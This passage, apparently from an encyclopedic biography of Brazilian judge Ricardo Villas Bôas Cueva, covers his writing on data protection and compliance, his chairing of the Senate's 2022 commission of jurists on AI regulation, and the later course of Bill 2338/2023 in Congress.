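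Cueva called Brazilian data protection insufficient and, five months later, voted against a woman who asked for more of it. These positions are consistent if the legislature should fill the gap, as his answers to the Senate in 2011 would suggest. The best reply is Bellizze's argument that the Constitution and existing statutes already protected privacy, so a person with a good claim did not have to wait for Congress. Congress passed the LGPD in July 2018, two months after the judgment.

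A right to decide about one's own data also has a practical weakness. People accept terms they have not read, often because they need the service, and their consent then legitimises the profiling that worried Cueva. The LGPD only partly addresses this, since it requires consent to be free and informed but also allows data to be processed on nine other legal grounds, several of which do not depend on the individual's wishes.

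### Compliance

Cueva's other main subject was the compliance programme, a company's internal rules and controls for preventing and detecting breaches of law. In *Compliance e defesa da concorrência*, a chapter in a book marking five years of Brazil's new competition law, Cueva (2018) treated such programmes as "regulated self-regulation". Under this model, the state sets the aims and incentives, each company writes rules suited to its own business, and the authorities check whether the rules work. The state can then rely on what the company knows about itself, since a sales director, for example, is more likely than an official to know which trade meetings might turn into a cartel.

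One section of the chapter discusses how Brazilian law treats anticorruption and antitrust compliance programmes differently. The anticorruption law of 2013 expressly makes a compliance programme a reason for a lower penalty. Under its 2015 implementing decree, a working programme reduced the fine by between one and four percentage points of turnover. The competition law has no such provision, so a company can't count on a lower fine for having an antitrust programme, although CADE can consider one as a sign of good faith.

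A good argument against equal treatment is that a cartel is usually the work of senior people, so its existence suggests that the programme failed or was never serious. If an authority lowers the fine anyway, companies may buy an impressive compliance manual without changing how they behave. An authority can avoid this by rewarding only programmes that detected the offence or led the company to report it, but then it must examine how each programme worked in practice.

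### Edited books and artificial intelligence

Cueva is better known in these fields for books he edited than for his own chapters. With Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília and another former CADE commissioner, he edited *Compliance: perspectivas e desafios dos programas de conformidade* (2018) and a later volume on compliance and data protection policies. In 2020 he edited a book on putting the LGPD into practice with Danilo Doneda and Laura Schertel Mendes, two of Brazil's leading data protection scholars. Andrighi had cited Doneda's view that the Marco Civil protects personal data only partially in the search case.

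The editors of such a collection choose the subjects and invite the authors, but each author is responsible for their own chapter. The LGPD book is therefore poor evidence of what Cueva thought about any particular article of the law, but it does show that he had worked with Mendes at least two years before the Senate appointed them both to its AI commission.

He had also written about artificial intelligence before then, in the chapter *Inteligência artificial no Judiciário*, published in 2020 in a collection on AI and court procedure. His own court, the STJ, had begun using a system called Athos in 2019. It groups appeals with similar wording so that the judges can decide a recurring question once.

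## Chairing the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

In early 2022 the Senate had three bills on artificial intelligence before it. Senators had introduced Bills 5.051/2019 and 872/2021. The third, Bill 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had passed the Chamber of Deputies in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. It consisted mostly of principles, and the Senate wanted a single substitute text for all three bills.

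Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Bismarck defending his approach at the commission's first meeting. He said he had deliberately not tried to foresee every problem, because he wanted Brazil to produce patents, university research and wealth from AI. *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post from the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, called the bill a "tragedy" and suggested its drafters had left it thin on purpose so that companies could do as they liked. A less political objection is that a rule against discrimination by AI doesn't tell a bank what to test before it lets software refuse loans, so a judge has to work that out after someone has been refused one.

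Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission of jurists by Act 4 of 17 February 2022 and gave it 120 days. Cueva chaired the 18-member commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The other members included Danilo Doneda, Ana Frazão, the consumer law scholar Claudia Lima Marques, Miriam Wimmer of the national data protection authority, Bruno Bioni of the research organisation Data Privacy Brazil, and two Senate officials. All were lawyers by training because, according to IRIS, the Senate's rules exclude anyone else.

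### Why Pacheco chose Cueva

Pacheco was ill on the day of the first meeting, so Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur for the three bills, read out his message. Pacheco praised the members as qualified people from universities, legal practice and public service, but did not explain why Cueva should lead them. Frazão, who had edited books with Cueva, said the commission could not have had more suitable leaders. Almost everyone else who spoke that morning was equally polite. Nobody mentioned Cueva's years at CADE or as a government attorney.

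The rest of the explanation for Cueva's appointment is inference. The Senate often puts an STJ judge in charge of such commissions: Luiz Fux chaired the one on civil procedure in 2009, Herman Benjamin the one on consumer law in 2010 and Luis Felipe Salomão the one on arbitration in 2013. Among the court's judges, Cueva was an obvious candidate for AI because he had published on data protection and on AI in the courts. He had also been in touch with Pacheco. At the commission's first meeting, Cueva said he had thanked Pacheco in person when Congress promulgated Constitutional Amendment 115, a week before Act 4. The amendment made data protection a fundamental right.

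Cueva may have helped create the commission. Estela Aranha, another member, thanked him and Mendes for its creation, and Fabrício da Mota Alves later said that it had begun with Doneda, but Mendes credited Pacheco and Gomes. If the experts proposed the commission, Pacheco may have accepted Cueva as chair as part of their proposal, without comparing him with other judges.

### The first meeting

At the installation on 30 March, Cueva said that Brazil had already moved past the question of whether to regulate AI. He listed five principles on which he saw relative agreement: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, security, and accountability. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted these principles in 2019.

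He found it harder to say how far a law should go beyond principles. The technology was young, and he thought it risky to answer questions "that have not yet been formulated". But he also called the European Union's draft AI law relevant, and that draft set stricter rules in advance for dangerous activities, such as subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's age or disability, and some uses of biometric identification.

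A company can check a fixed list of high-risk AI uses to see whether the rules apply to it, but the list can miss a danger that appears a year later. A general principle covers the new danger, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court decides. The commission eventually chose a list that an authority could update.

Cueva also insisted that the commission hear people who disagreed with each other, which he considered essential to its legitimacy. Oliveira reports in *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project*, an account from Bioni's organisation, Cueva's assurance that companies, civil society and international organisations would all have a say.

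### Hearings and the division of work

The commission held twelve panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. The Senado Federal's programme, *Audiências Públicas*, lists speakers from Google, Meta and the national confederation of industry, as well as academics and rights groups. Cueva moderated only the first panel, on what a law should regulate.

In testimony recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Jamila Venturini of the rights group Derechos Digitales gave the example of an algorithm that Brazil had used during the pandemic to decide who received emergency aid. According to research she cited, no human reviewed the decisions and people who were refused had no administrative appeal, so many went to court. Some had been refused because the government's databases were out of date. A right to contest the decision before an official would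 have been quicker for them and would have reduced the courts' workload. Venturini also asked for more time and for more people to take part.

On 18 May the commission met for 23 minutes to take stock. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), show how Cueva and Mendes divided the work. Mendes summarised more than 20 hours of hearings. She reported broad agreement that the law needed concrete duties as well as principles, which she thought were more useful to judges than to software developers. Speakers had firmly criticised the Chamber's rules on liability but disagreed over whether one central authority or the existing sector regulators should enforce the law. Cueva opened the meeting, praised her summary, invited members to send her corrections and closed it.

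Mendes prepared the work plan and coordinated the text. Five subgroups, led by Doneda, Wimmer, Bioni, Clara Iglesias Keller and Mariana Valente, drafted its chapters. Cueva ran the meetings, put questions to the vote and dealt with the Senate. At Cueva's request, Pacheco gave the commission another 120 days. It needed the extra time because the original plan left only about two months between the last outside speaker and the final report.

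Mendes credited Cueva with much of the work of reaching unanimity, and Marques called his leadership gentle and decisive. Cueva said at the end that members had voiced their opinions "intensely" in internal meetings and very little in public ones. The public minutes therefore show how he led the commission, but not which clauses he argued for or gave up.

### Cueva's criticism of the Chamber's bill

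His own views are clearest in his speech of 9 June, at the opening of a two-day international seminar. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former German constitutional judge Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and an official from the European Commission. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva began with the arguments on both sides: early regulation might stifle innovation, but the lack of a law could also discourage investment, because companies would not know what courts might later hold against them.

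He then criticized Bill 21/2020, which he said drew on both European and American approaches. Its definition of AI and attention to risk were European, but it had no outright bans and did not define high-risk uses in advance. The idea of leaving supervision to many separate agencies came from the United States. He agreed with critics who found the bill vague and ambiguous, with no criteria for applying it to actual cases.

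He was most critical of its rules on liability. Under the bill, a victim would normally have to prove that someone had been at fault. Suppose a company's recruitment software rejects a woman because of her race. She can't see how the software works, so she would struggle to show that its developer or the employer was careless. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the system harmed her. Supporters of strict liability usually argue that those who build and use a system can best prevent the harm or insure against it. Opponents argue that even a careful company may have to pay, which could deter small firms from offering useful products.

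Cueva said that the Chamber had gone against world trends by choosing fault-based liability. This was his weakest argument, partly because a rule's popularity abroad does not show that it suits Brazil. The trend was also less clear than he suggested, since in September 2022 the European Commission proposed AI liability rules that kept fault as the basis and only made it easier to prove. He also complained that the bill ignored consumer protection law, but Mendes later said that the bill had preserved the strict liability in Brazil's consumer code.

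He also said the bill's critics had suggested compulsory insurance, with a fund to compensate victims whom no policy covered. Mendes mentioned neither in her summary of the final draft.

### The draft

The draft would give people affected by any AI system, whatever its level of risk, the right to know that they were dealing with one, to receive an explanation, to contest decisions that significantly affected them, and to have a human take part. They would also have rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination. The draft would ban three uses: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, similar exploitation of vulnerable groups, and general scoring of citizens by the state. High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, would require documentation, testing, automatic logs and measures against bias. Suppliers and operators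 of high-risk or banned systems would be strictly liable for harm, each to the extent of its part in it. For other systems, courts would presume fault unless the defendant disproved it. An authority chosen by the executive branch would supervise compliance and could impose penalties.

The draft thus met Cueva's main objections of June, but he was not necessarily its source, since many of the same objections had come up at the hearings. The draft's split between strict liability and presumed fault matches a European Parliament proposal that Dora Kaufman, a professor in São Paulo, had described to the commission in the spring.

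The members approved the report on 1 December. Cueva asked those in favour to stay as they were, and nobody objected. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he said the text reflected a consensus, or at least the average of the opinions the members had collected. They had feared they might "err on the side of too little or too much".

The commission sought a middle position on police use of facial recognition. Several speakers at the hearings had wanted to ban it. The commission chose to prohibit real-time biometric identification for public security unless Congress passed a separate law setting conditions. Both sides could accept this, partly because it left the hardest decision to Congress.

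Cueva delivered the report on 6 December, two days after Doneda's death. It was more than 900 pages long, including a draft law of just over 40 articles. He read out a long list, which he called tedious, of the hearings and seminar panels to show how widely the commission had consulted. The commission had also received 102 written submissions. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he again hoped that the commission had not gone too far or fallen short, and said that the report justified each of its political and technical choices.

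The commission deliberately left jobs, the environment and public investment to later policy. Juliano Maranhão, a member who had studied AI and law since the 1990s, explained that it had concentrated on suppliers, operators, users and the people AI affects. The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before the vote.

### Criticism of the members and of the European model

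Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members and that its members came from too few regions. This mattered for the commission's work as well as for fairness, since Mendes herself had said that Brazil's inequality and structural racism could worsen the risks of AI.

According to IRIS, which belongs to the network, the commission responded with its hearings. About a quarter of the 60 speakers were Black, a share IRIS considered low but a substantial advance. Speakers such as the computer scientist Nina da Hora also brought technical knowledge that the members lacked. But the hearings were only a partial answer, because a guest who speaks for fifteen minutes has much less influence than a member who helps write the text over several months. The rule on legal training explains why the commission had no engineers,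 but not its racial makeup, since Brazil has many Black lawyers.

The other main criticism was that the jurists had followed Europe too closely. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion article, describes their draft as strongly inspired by a model that had drawn criticism, almost certainly the European Union's. In March, Cueva had named two of the draft's three banned uses as examples from the European proposal, and the European Union had also proposed to restrict the third, social scoring. Copying an unfinished law was also risky, since the European Union did not adopt its AI Act until 2024.

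The best defense of the commission is that it studied other countries' rules and changed what it borrowed. It asked the Senate's advisers to survey AI rules in more than thirty OECD countries, according to *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a report from IDP, where Mendes teaches. But about two thirds of OECD members are European, so the survey is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. The draft itself is better evidence. The European Commission's original proposal had no general list of rights for affected people, whereas the Brazilian jurists made such a list the first part of their system. They also added duties for public bodies, such as consulting the public before using a high-risk system.

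### Bill 2338/2023 in Congress

Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. That August, the Senate set up a committee of its own members to examine it along with the earlier bills, and Gomes again became rapporteur. The jurists' work was over, and senators, who were free to change the draft, proposed almost 200 amendments.

The committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, as Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024) reported. It used a symbolic vote, in which senators do not record individual positions. A deal between government and opposition had made this possible. The opposition feared that references to "information integrity" would threaten free speech, so Gomes removed the concept from the criteria for classifying systems as high-risk, according to Brasil de Fato. He kept it as one of the law's general foundations.

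Gomes also deleted an article that went well beyond the dispute over speech. It would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and the environment before selling a system. André Fernandes, who runs a law and technology institute in Recife, thought the changes weakened the bill but might have little effect, because the principle of information integrity remained. That is rather optimistic, given that the jurists had written their draft largely because principles without specific duties had seemed inadequate.

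The senators also changed the supervision, giving existing sector regulators the lead within a national system and a central authority full powers only where no such regulator exists. This partly returned to the decentralised model that Cueva had described in the Chamber's bill, but added a coordinating body. Banks and health insurers would deal with regulators that already know their business, but companies working in several sectors might face different interpretations of the same law.

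Copyright also became more prominent. The jurists had proposed a right to use and mine data, which Valente had defended because Brazilian researchers faced legal uncertainty that competitors in some other countries did not. The bill now also requires AI developers to pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). Payment would help journalists and artists but raise the cost of training models in Brazil.

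The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024) and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September and a seminar in Fortaleza that November. Data Privacy Brazil (2025) summarised the hearings.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta had reason to seek agreement, since any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the senators, who could reject them. Ribeiro was still rapporteur during the election campaign in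 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

The bill was still in the Chamber in early November 2026, almost four years after Cueva delivered the draft. It will not lapse when a newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate.
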